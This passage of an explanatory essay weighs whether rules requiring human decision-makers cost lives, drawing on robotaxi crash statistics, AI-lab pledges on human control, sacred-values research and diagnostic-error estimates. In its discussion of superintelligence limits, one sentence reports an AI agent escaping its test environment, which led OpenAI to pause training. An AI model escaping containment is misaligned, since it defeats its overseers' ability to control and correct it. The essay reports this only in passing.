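# Arguments that insisting on human decision-makers costs lives and welfare

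## What does the argument say, and what does it oppose?

Many laws, professional codes and policies require a human to make, or at least approve, certain decisions, even where a machine could make them. Human authority is the power of people to make, approve or overturn a decision that a machine could make. A human-decision rule is a law, policy or norm that secures this power. Defenders of such rules appeal to accountability and dignity, or to the danger of depending on systems that nobody can stop. Critics answer that the rules harm people, such as those whom human drivers kill, patients whose illness a doctor missed and software would have caught, and applicants who wait months for an official to open a file. The critics make claims about both numbers and morality, and people dispute both.

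Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, made this argument about driving in a New York Times essay in December 2025. He had studied safety data from about 100 million miles of driving, released by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, and concluded that the cars were a public health breakthrough. He argued that delaying them is like continuing a medical trial after the treatment has plainly worked. In a medical trial, some patients receive the treatment and others receive a placebo or the usual care. A committee reviews the results while the trial is running and stops it if the treatment has plainly worked, because continuing would leave the comparison group without something that would help them.

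The comparison with a clinical trial assumes that a difference in outcomes has one likely cause and that only outcomes matter. The first assumption is reasonable in a trial because patients are assigned to treatment at random. Waymo, however, picks the cities its cars drive in, and somebody has to estimate how human drivers would have done on the same streets. The second fits a trial committee, which considers only what happens to patients. Nobody thinks a placebo is worth having for its own sake, but some people think human control is.

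Slotkin encountered that view in a radio interview, NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*. He described a teenager thrown through a windshield in a crash, and cited the more than 100 people who die on American roads each day. "If this was a disease, we would have declared war," he said. The host, Ailsa Chang, replied that she trusted human supervision: "I want a human to be able to intervene in potentially risky situations." Slotkin called that natural, and compared it to the confidence of people who think they can drive after two drinks. He said people feel in control when they drive, and fear a robot they cannot control even if it is statistically the better driver. He also thought that people accept recklessness from human drivers as a trade-off for getting around but expect perfection from machines, and that the right standard lies somewhere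 in between.

### Three kinds of human-decision rule

Chang was asking for a fairly weak kind of human-decision rule. The kinds differ in what happens when the human does nothing.

Under a must-decide rule, a person makes the choice and a machine may at most supply information. If the person does nothing, no decision is made. The clearest example concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

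Under a must-approve rule, a machine recommends an answer, and a human with the final say accepts or overrules it. A radiologist who signs off on a program's reading of a scan works this way.

Under a may-override rule, the machine acts by itself unless a person steps in. A rule like this is why self-driving test cars have a safety driver behind the wheel.

These rules differ in how much they sacrifice. A must-decide rule sacrifices everything the machine would have done better. A must-approve rule sacrifices speed, because each case waits for a person. It also reduces accuracy when the person overrules a correct recommendation, but improves it when the person catches a mistake. A may-override rule brings gains and losses only when someone intervenes, though people must also be paid to watch. So evidence that software reads scans better than doctors do is a case against requiring doctors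 to read them, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor should still approve the result or be able to reverse it.

### Human control as a commitment without a price

Company heads and politicians now talk about human authority as something they would not give up in exchange for other benefits. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future, and that they thought every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same.

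In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman credit AI with speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, and they call it imperative to keep building smarter systems. By insisting on human control, they are therefore prepared, on paper, to forgo cures. Their position does not depend on the machines being faulty, so a better safety record would not settle the matter. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match what people want, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

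The rest of the proposal is much less firm. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not name a first limit, anyone to check that laboratories keep to it, or a penalty for breaking it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, read the post as a fancy way of announcing no limits at all (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary under the same title). He has a point about the limits, but Altman and Brockman can move them without contradicting themselves, because a cap on capability is only a means to human control, which they declare non-negotiable. A more awkward problem is that a promise nobody can check is easy to make. OpenAI did pause the training of its strongest models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped its test environment, at what the company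 called a real competitive disadvantage. That is some evidence that it will accept losses to keep control, though a temporary pause is much less than never giving up control.

Dario Amodei, who runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, took a different position on the same day. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, he called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. One can ask whether six weeks of extra safety work is worth six weeks of lost progress, a question that "never" does not raise.

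Governments have made similar declarations about war. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. Chinese officials had expressed a similar view in September, when Xi offered Trump a continuing dialogue on AI and joint work against its misuse, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*.

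"Involved" is a vague word, though. It covers a general who chooses the target, one who approves a target that software has chosen, and one who watches a screen and can press a stop button. The account of the 2026 agreement could fit any of these three rules, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower and much clearer.

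None of these people was talking about taxis or X-rays. A city full of driverless cars does not obviously threaten humanity's control over its own future, so Altman and Brockman could consistently welcome one. Slotkin's argument applies to their position only if someone shows that general human control depends on rules that require human decisions in ordinary fields, or adds up the benefits from many fields into a case against human authority as such.

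### Protected values, sacred values and trade-offs

Psychologists have studied commitments of this form for about thirty years. A protected value is one that its holder refuses to give up for any benefit. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca developed the idea in *Protected Values* (1997), proposing that such values are absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about their consequences. If so, the amount of damage should matter little to the holder, and people should mind breaking the rule themselves more than they mind others breaking it. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives the example of people with a protected value for forests, who think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even when the purchase would change neither the share price nor what anyone else does.

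Baron and Leshner tested for such a value by describing an action, such as cutting all the trees in an old-growth forest, and asking whether enough benefit could make it acceptable or whether it was never acceptable, "no matter how great the benefits". People who answer "never" have a protected value, at least when first asked, though Baron and Leshner found these answers less firm than they sound. The same question can test whether human authority is a protected value, for instance by asking whether it would be acceptable to let a machine sentence offenders if the benefits were great enough.

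In economic terms, the person who answers "never" treats the value as worth infinitely more than anything else. This makes the usual calculations of public policy unworkable. Suppose an agency asks a hundred people what a forest is worth and averages their answers. If ninety-nine name a sum and one says infinity, the average is infinite and the other ninety-nine answers have no effect. If another person then claims infinite value for something that conflicts with preserving the forest, the agency cannot decide at all.

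A sacred value is the same kind of value, but shared by a community. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define it as a value to which a moral community gives infinite significance, so that members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues set this definition beside Baron and Spranca's and treat the two as closely related. The main addition is the community, whose members grow angry at anyone who even considers an exchange. Tetlock and colleagues write that "to compare is to destroy". A parent who works out the cash value of a child, for example, has already failed as a parent, whatever the figure. They also caution that a community's declared policy towards a sacred value shows what its members profess, which their actual choices may contradict. This caution applies to the statements of 2026.

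Tetlock and colleagues sort exchanges by what lies on each side:

- A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when you pay someone to clean your house.
- A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money or convenience. Selling your vote is an example.
- A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a hospital has a single liver and two dying children who need it.

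The researchers wrote the liver case as a story about a hospital director choosing between two children. In a taboo version, the director could either save a five-year-old called Johnny or keep $1,000,000 for equipment and salaries. Readers thought better of him for agonising over the children, but worse of him for agonising over the money.

Much of the disagreement over human-decision rules depends on which of these trade-offs people think they face. If driverless taxis are described as a way to save on wages, giving up human control for their sake looks like a taboo trade-off. Slotkin starts from the teenager in the trauma bay, so human control is weighed against a life, and weighing the two is no longer shameful. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who meet taboo trade-offs with outrage often go along with them once someone presents them as routine or tragic.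 It is harder to present the trade-off as tragic in the case of slow offices, where applicants often lose time or money, though a late decision on a disability claim can do much greater harm.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. When humans make decisions of a certain kind, they cause harm by error at some rate, h.
2. A machine making the same decisions would cause harm by error at a lower rate, m.
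3. A human-decision rule keeps the human in place.
4. People therefore suffer harm that they need not suffer.
5. No value that the rule serves outweighs this harm.

The conclusion is that the rule ought to go, or at least to loosen.

Steps 1 and 2 require measurement, and both rates must cover the same decisions under the same conditions. If a machine reads clear scans more accurately than a doctor reads difficult ones, that doesn't show that the machine is better. Step 3, which is easy to overlook, requires that the law be the obstacle. A town may lack driverless taxis because the law forbids them or because no company has chosen to operate there, and repealing the law saves lives only in the first case. Step 4 follows from the first three.

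Step 5 is the moral premise, and it does not follow from any measurement. Someone who holds human authority as a protected value will reject it whatever h and m turn out to be. Crash data could therefore refute Slotkin's argument but not this opponent's. Others might reject step 5 less absolutely. A person might accept ten extra deaths a year to keep judges human but not ten thousand, and the size of the harm would then matter a great deal.

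### Calculating avoidable harm

Avoidable harm is the harm that occurs under a human-decision rule minus the harm that would occur without it, including any new errors that machines would make. In the simplest case

avoidable harm = V × (h − m)

where V is the number of decisions that would change hands if the rule went. Take invented figures. Humans make four million decisions of some kind a year and cause harm in 5 of every 10,000, which comes to 2,000 injuries. A machine could take over one million of these decisions, and it would cause harm in 2 of every 10,000. The avoidable harm is 1,000,000 × (0.0005 − 0.0002), or 300 injuries a year.

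The formula means little unless the injuries on both sides are of similar gravity and there are enough decisions to estimate the rates. Driving and radiology easily meet the second condition. The decision to launch a nuclear weapon does not, because V is close to zero and there is no track record from which to estimate h or m. Leaders have been most definite about human control over nuclear weapons, where this argument is hardest to apply.

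People who use the argument tend to make three mistakes, all of which inflate the result. The most common is to count all the harm that humans cause as avoidable. In the example, this gives 2,000 injuries instead of the correct 300, because it includes three million decisions that would have stayed with humans. The estimate can also be too low. In the interview, Slotkin offered a made-up case in which driverless cars reach 30 per cent adoption and road deaths fall by 40 per cent. If every driver were equally dangerous, handing over 30 per cent of the driving could prevent at most 30 per cent of the deaths, even with flawless machines. The rest of the fall would need another explanation, such as the machines replacing the worst drivers first or making the roads safer for everybody. So h must be the error rate in the decisions that are handed over, and the formula leaves out any effect on the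 others.

A second mistake is to set m at zero, which would give 500 injuries in the example. Machines make errors, including some that a human driver would not make. Waymo had to recall its software because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Slotkin replied that impatient humans do the same thing hundreds of thousands of times a year, and that an update can quickly correct the robot. That is a fair reason to expect m to fall. But machine errors also differ from human ones, because a fault in shared software is present in every car until the update arrives. The calculation has to use the m of the machine that would actually be on the road.

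The last mistake is to ignore other remedies. If a second human check or better training brought the human rate in the example down from 5 in 10,000 to 3, replacing the humans would prevent only 100 more injuries among the million decisions. The remedy would also help with the three million decisions that no machine can take over. Defenders of human-decision rules often point to such remedies, including speed cameras, second readings of scans and extra staff in a benefits office, which all leave human authority in place. But they can fairly count only the remedies that somebody is going to fund, because the 300 injuries that replacement would prevent at the current human rate will continue until a remedy is in place.

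## How many road deaths would machines prevent?

Crashes killed 39,254 people on American roads in 2024 and about 36,640 in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. About 7,770 people died between January and March 2026, 4.3 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to the agency's latest *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. The World Health Organization estimated that there were 1.19 million road deaths worldwide in 2021.

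Advocates of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators recorded a "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the last failure in the chain of events before the collision, and assigned it to a driver 94 per cent of the time. NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver glances at a phone and hits someone crossing a wide, unlit road half a mile from the nearest crossing, the glance is the critical reason, but a street lamp or a lower speed limit might also have saved the pedestrian.

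So the figure does not show that machines would prevent 94 per cent of crashes, or that better roads could prevent only the other 6 per cent. A machine prevents a crash only where it would have driven better than the human, and it has failures of its own. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) mentions driverless cars that drove into flood water, and Waymos that froze at junctions across San Francisco when a power cut in December 2025 put out the traffic lights.

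### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, because other American operators do not publish how far their cars drive without a human. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95 per cent, with about 3 crashes compared with the 58 Waymo would have expected from human drivers.

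Waymo estimates the human rate in four steps:

1. It takes police records from the counties where it operates and counts the passenger vehicles that crashed, leaving out freeways.
2. It divides that count by the miles such vehicles drove. Counting vehicles rather than crashes matters. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A taxi fleet's record is of the second kind.
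3. It raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. The third step is the easiest to question because it applies a national estimate to five particular places. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo does not apply this correction to serious injuries or to crashes that set off an airbag, where the reductions are 95 and 82 per cent respectively.

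The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis can use that average if they would replace an average mix of driving. It is too high a benchmark for a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take one, because that person's own risk is lower, and nobody has the mileage figures for sober drivers alone that a better benchmark would need. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and the driverless cars still had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury.

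Waymo's method has been peer reviewed in two studies, the first covering 7.1 million miles and the second 56.7 million. The second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues, sorted crashes into eleven types. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, and that the researchers found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. Waymo uses the same method for its latest figures and lets anyone download the underlying data.

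### Outside checks on the figures

The main check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding the human crashes that police never hear of, whereas the IIHS study removed the driverless crashes that no ordinary driver would have reported. Until 2025 operators had to tell NHTSA about contacts as slight as a scraped undercarriage. The researchers read the reports on 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

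That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. The injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, even though Teoh and colleagues used a human injury rate less than half the one Waymo used. Because the two methods adjust opposite sides of the comparison, their agreement is better evidence than repeating either method would be.

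The 81 per cent reduction is based on only 14 injury crashes, however. In seven more, the severity of any injury was unknown, and counting all seven would bring the reduction down to about 72 per cent. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. The choice of area could also matter, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo cars that drove mostly in San Francisco itself with people driving all over the urban region, including Oakland.

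The study is not wholly independent either, because the mileage data come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist of good methods with Waymo employees. Six months before the study, Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, complained to Zipper that he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis of the cars' safety. The study still addresses much of that complaint, but nobody has supplied the experiments Liu also wanted, which would control for weather and road conditions.

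Other outsiders have looked at who hits whom. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in most of the others someone else also drove into the Waymo. These accounts call for some caution because they come from Waymo's own reports. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to read similar reports from all operators. The structured data on points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the operators' written descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact data for the main test. In rear-end crashes of some severity, the driverless car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck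 it. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

When Waymo's cars contribute to a crash, it is usually by stopping in a bad place. In October 2025, one strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, and the company's comparison covers only crashes in which something touches its car, so a crash of this kind would not count even on an ordinary street. Police data also exclude human-driven cars that were not touched, but if machines make this mistake more often than people do, the comparison makes them look safer than they are.

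A Waymo on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt, and about half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. Jang estimated the effect of this using crashes severe enough to cause a significant injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those with driverless cars and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger aboard, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result, but a passenger should still expect a smaller gain than 82 per cent.

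### Why deaths are harder to compare than injuries

The United States had 1.19 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). At the 2024 rate, human drivers would have had about 3.2 deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would, by chance, have one death or none over that distance about 17 per cent of the time. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone, so the statistical case for its cars relies on injuries.

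Some critics have compared Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers anyway. Zipper reports that in their first 127 million miles, Waymos had been in two fatal crashes without being directly responsible for either. In one, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the rider. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and found a worse rate than that of American drivers, who go about 80 million miles per death.

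This calculation mixes two units. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's figure of two counts every fatal crash involving its cars. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. In their cities, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. The difference is far too small to prove that Waymo is safer, but its cars no longer appear deadlier.

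The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out the underlying problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, an equally dangerous fleet has a probability of e^(−rn) of covering n miles without a death. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, that probability has to fall to 5 per cent, which requires

n ≈ 3 / r

At the 2025 death rate, this requires about 272 million miles without a death. A single death raises the requirement, and showing that a fleet is slightly better than people takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse. The RAND researchers conclude, in an abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, that demonstrating safety could take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, and that the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that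 far. They thought developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release.

Waymo got around the difficulty by releasing its cars one city at a time and measuring injuries, which are hundreds of times more common than deaths. Its cars now drive about 200 million miles a year. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, has said that comparing deaths requires one or two billion miles. At its present pace, Waymo would reach one billion in under four years, or sooner if its fleet grows.

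Koopman also argues that companies should reset the count after every major software update, because the new version may drive differently. Resetting would delay any conclusion about deaths for a long time, but it would delay conclusions about injuries much less. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles in three months. Over that distance, human drivers would have roughly 190 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars would have about 34 at their average rate so far. Three months of data would therefore be enough to detect a serious deterioration.

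RAND's second study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), modelled a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and compared it with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly every scenario, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, because fleets take a long time to grow and the cars improve with use. Waymo still cites RAND's modelling to explain why it does not wait for perfection.

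The result assumes that early crashes do not lead the public or regulators to shut the programme down. Teoh and colleagues point out that two notorious crashes ended the programmes of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise, whose car dragged an injured woman in 2023. The choice between a 10 per cent and a 75 per cent threshold has also become less pressing, because Waymo has already passed the stricter one for injuries on city streets.

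### A national estimate

Suppose machines took over a tenth of the miles that Americans drive. At the 2025 death rate, people driving those miles would cause 3,664 deaths a year. Machines that caused 50 per cent fewer deaths would save about 1,800 lives a year, and machines that caused 80 per cent fewer would save about 2,900. For comparison, deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, and driverless cars contributed almost nothing to that fall. Waymo drove roughly 120 million miles in 2025, and human drivers would have caused one or two deaths over that distance.

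The share of miles is the most optimistic number in the estimate. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and a tenth of that is more than 1,600 times what Waymo now covers. At its present size, Waymo would save about two lives a year if its cars were involved in 80 per cent fewer deaths. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* cites a forecast by S&P Global Mobility that driverless vehicles will make up 0.5 per cent of the American light-vehicle market in 2035, or about 85,000 vehicles. If each drove 60,000 miles a year, roughly what a Waymo drives now, they would cover about 0.15 per cent of the national total. Even several years of sales at that level would leave the share far below a tenth. Repealing every human-driver law would not close that gap, because production, price and people's attachment to their own cars are larger obstacles.

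The 80 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from injuries on city streets in places with little snow, and many people die on fast roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out. There is reason to expect a large reduction there too, since machines do not drink or read text messages, and distracted drivers alone killed 3,208 people in 2024, according to Skeptic. But machines also make new errors on freeways. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some had entered closed freeway construction zones. Other companies' cars may do worse than Waymo's, but nobody can check this without mileage figures.

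The number of deaths prevented also depends on how much people drive. Zipper points out that if driverless cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers but people drove 30 per cent more, crashes would rise by 4 per cent, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. The arithmetic is correct if machines do all the driving, but 20 per cent is far below any measured figure for Waymo. If machines were 80 per cent safer, they could drive five miles for every human mile they replaced before the benefit disappeared. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey only adds risk, because it removes no human driving.

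This is a practical concern because driverless taxis often run empty. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without a passenger. If that held nationally, moving someone one mile would take two miles of driving, instead of one in a private car. If machines took over a tenth of the miles people travel by car, and had 80 per cent fewer deaths per mile driven, the empty miles would reduce the number of lives saved from about 2,900 to about 2,200. With 50 per cent fewer deaths per mile, machines would save no lives, because twice the driving at half the risk produces the same number of deaths. Shared rides or shorter trips between customers would improve the result.

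### Laws that keep a human driver

Several American states and cities have considered requiring a person in the car. A New York State bill, the Take the Wheel Act, would require a person to drive every taxi and other for-hire vehicle, which makes it a must-decide rule. Senator Josh Hawley's draft federal legislation of 2025 would require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles on public roads, which is closer to a may-override rule. Skeptic argues that this second kind of rule is also effectively a ban, since the point of a driverless taxi is to run without a human operator.

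In *Please let the robots have this one*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper defends driverless cars and reports that Massachusetts and Washington State have considered similar requirements. At a hearing in Boston, city councillor Julia Mejia told Waymo's representatives that admitting its cars meant "creating an opportunity for people to choose to not support humans". As of spring 2026, according to The New Republic, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani had let Waymo's testing permit expire, and Governor Kathy Hochul had withdrawn a proposal to allow driverless taxis elsewhere in the state. The magazine also reported that the Washington DC council had seemed ready to stall the taxis until one member, Charles Allen, introduced a bill to let them operate.

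There is a similar dispute over trucks. California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human driver aboard autonomous trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023, saying existing regulators had enough power. The Teamsters union has backed a Nevada bill for commercial vehicles over 26,000 pounds. The companies want a federal law that would stop states and cities from making such rules.

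Many supporters of these bills do not appeal to human authority as a protected value. The New York bill's justification includes preserving livelihoods, and the Teamsters describe theirs as a defence of middle-class jobs. This position is awkward once the safety evidence is good, because supporters of the human-driver rule are then making the trade expected of the machine's advocates, something sacred for money. The rule protects incomes but allows some additional injuries and perhaps deaths.

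The harm to a single city from turning away driverless cars is modest so far. By Waymo's own figures, its 21 million miles in Austin correspond to about 58 fewer injury crashes, three or four of them serious. At the national death rate, human drivers would have caused about a quarter of one death over the same distance. A city that turned away a fleet of that size would have dozens more injury crashes, but probably no noticeable difference in its count of road deaths.

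### Other ways to reduce road deaths

Zipper's main objection applies even if driverless cars are as safe as Waymo says. He argues that governments should start with whatever prevents the most deaths for the money, and he doubts that driverless cars do. He would prefer speed cameras, narrower traffic lanes, roundabouts, protected cycle lanes, limits on the size of SUVs, better buses and trains, and devices that stop a car from exceeding the speed limit. Helsinki and Oslo, neither of which has robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying.

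The New Republic makes a similar case and adds that the taxis have not visibly improved safety in the cities that have them. Pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose by 36 per cent between 2019 and 2023, although Waymo began its service there in 2020. But Waymo drove too few miles for any benefit to show in that figure. It covered about 7 million driverless miles in Phoenix from 2021 to 2023, while human drivers covered some 75 billion in the area. The magazine says the rise was not Waymo's fault.

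A better argument for the older measures is that they cover more driving. If cameras and lower speed limits cut deaths by 20 per cent on every road (an invented figure), they would save about 7,300 lives a year at the 2025 level. That is two and a half times as many as machines would save by driving a tenth of the miles with 80 per cent fewer deaths. Cameras affect every passing car as soon as they start working, while devices inside the car take much longer to spread. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told The New Republic that a new safety feature would probably take 25 years to reach the whole fleet. Zipper's speed limiters would face the same delay if regulators required them only in new cars.

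Bruce Schneier, a security researcher sometimes counted among the critics, finds both Slotkin's essay and the view of two authors hostile to road trials of autonomous vehicles compelling. He does not argue for transit or road design. One of the two authors had written that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. The analogy fails as stated, because nobody stops a cancer trial merely because some patients die. But it does point to a real difference, since pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part.

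Zipper and The New Republic both say that governments can pursue the older measures alongside driverless cars. Waymo adds that its cars take nothing from road budgets because private investors pay for them. Zipper still worries that officials who dislike removing a traffic lane may wait for the technology instead. That is plausible, though he does not name a city where it has happened. This risk is a reason to build the roundabouts rather than to keep human drivers in taxis.

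The two approaches overlap a little. If the 20 per cent cut came first, human drivers would be safer, so machines taking over a tenth of the miles would save about 2,200 lives instead of 2,900. Together the measures would save about 9,500. A government that built safer streets but still required human drivers would give up the 2,200 lives that machines would have saved.

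## How many patients are harmed by diagnoses that AI would have got right?

Diagnostic errors may contribute to ten times as many American deaths as car crashes do. The best-known estimate, from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), is that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a dangerous disease is missed or diagnosed late. About 371,000 of them die. Nobody knows how much of this harm AI could prevent, and trials with real patients have so far found much smaller gains than tests on written cases.

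### Where the figure of 795,000 comes from

Newman-Toker and colleagues had no national count of diagnostic errors, so they started from diseases. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied three numbers:

serious harm = cases per year × share missed × share of missed cases that end in death or permanent disability

About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year. Clinical studies suggest that doctors at first miss 17.5 per cent of strokes, or about 166,000. An estimated 56 per cent of those patients, about 94,000 people, die or become permanently disabled.

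The 15 diseases are the five most harmful in each of three groups (vascular events, infections and cancers). Including the other diseases in those groups brought the total to 603,000 cases of serious harm. Earlier research had attributed 75.8 per cent of all serious harm from diagnostic error to the same groups, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000. They give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

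Five diseases account for 39 per cent of the total:

| Disease | Cases per year | Share missed | Deaths and permanent disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% | 79,000 |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% | 68,000 |
| Blood clots in the veins | 320,000 | 20.4% | 35,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% | 32,000 |

Heart attacks are about as common as sepsis but account for only 10,000 cases of serious harm from misdiagnosis, because doctors miss just 1.5 per cent of them. Doctors miss 62 per cent of spinal abscesses, but only about 14,000 Americans a year have one. Americans make more than a billion healthcare visits a year, and Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that the chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis is less than 0.1 per cent per visit.

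### Criticism of the estimate

The last of the three numbers is the weakest. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), an editorial on the estimate in the journal that published it, explains that most studies of missed diagnoses do not record how much harm followed. Newman-Toker and colleagues therefore took an average from five other studies, in which 374 of 1,216 errors, or 30.8 per cent, led to death or permanent disability. They then adjusted this average for the severity of each disease.

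Two of the five studies asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably remember the worst ones. Two more searched medical records using warning signs that pick out patients who have come to harm. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports, which probably made its harm rate too low.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a recent review of hospital records, found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients. Five of the 52, or 9.6 per cent, suffered major harm. Using 9.6 per cent instead of the average of 30.8 would reduce the national total to about 250,000. Five patients are far too few to justify the change, and "major harm" may not mean quite the same thing in both sources, but 374 is not a large number either for estimating a national total.

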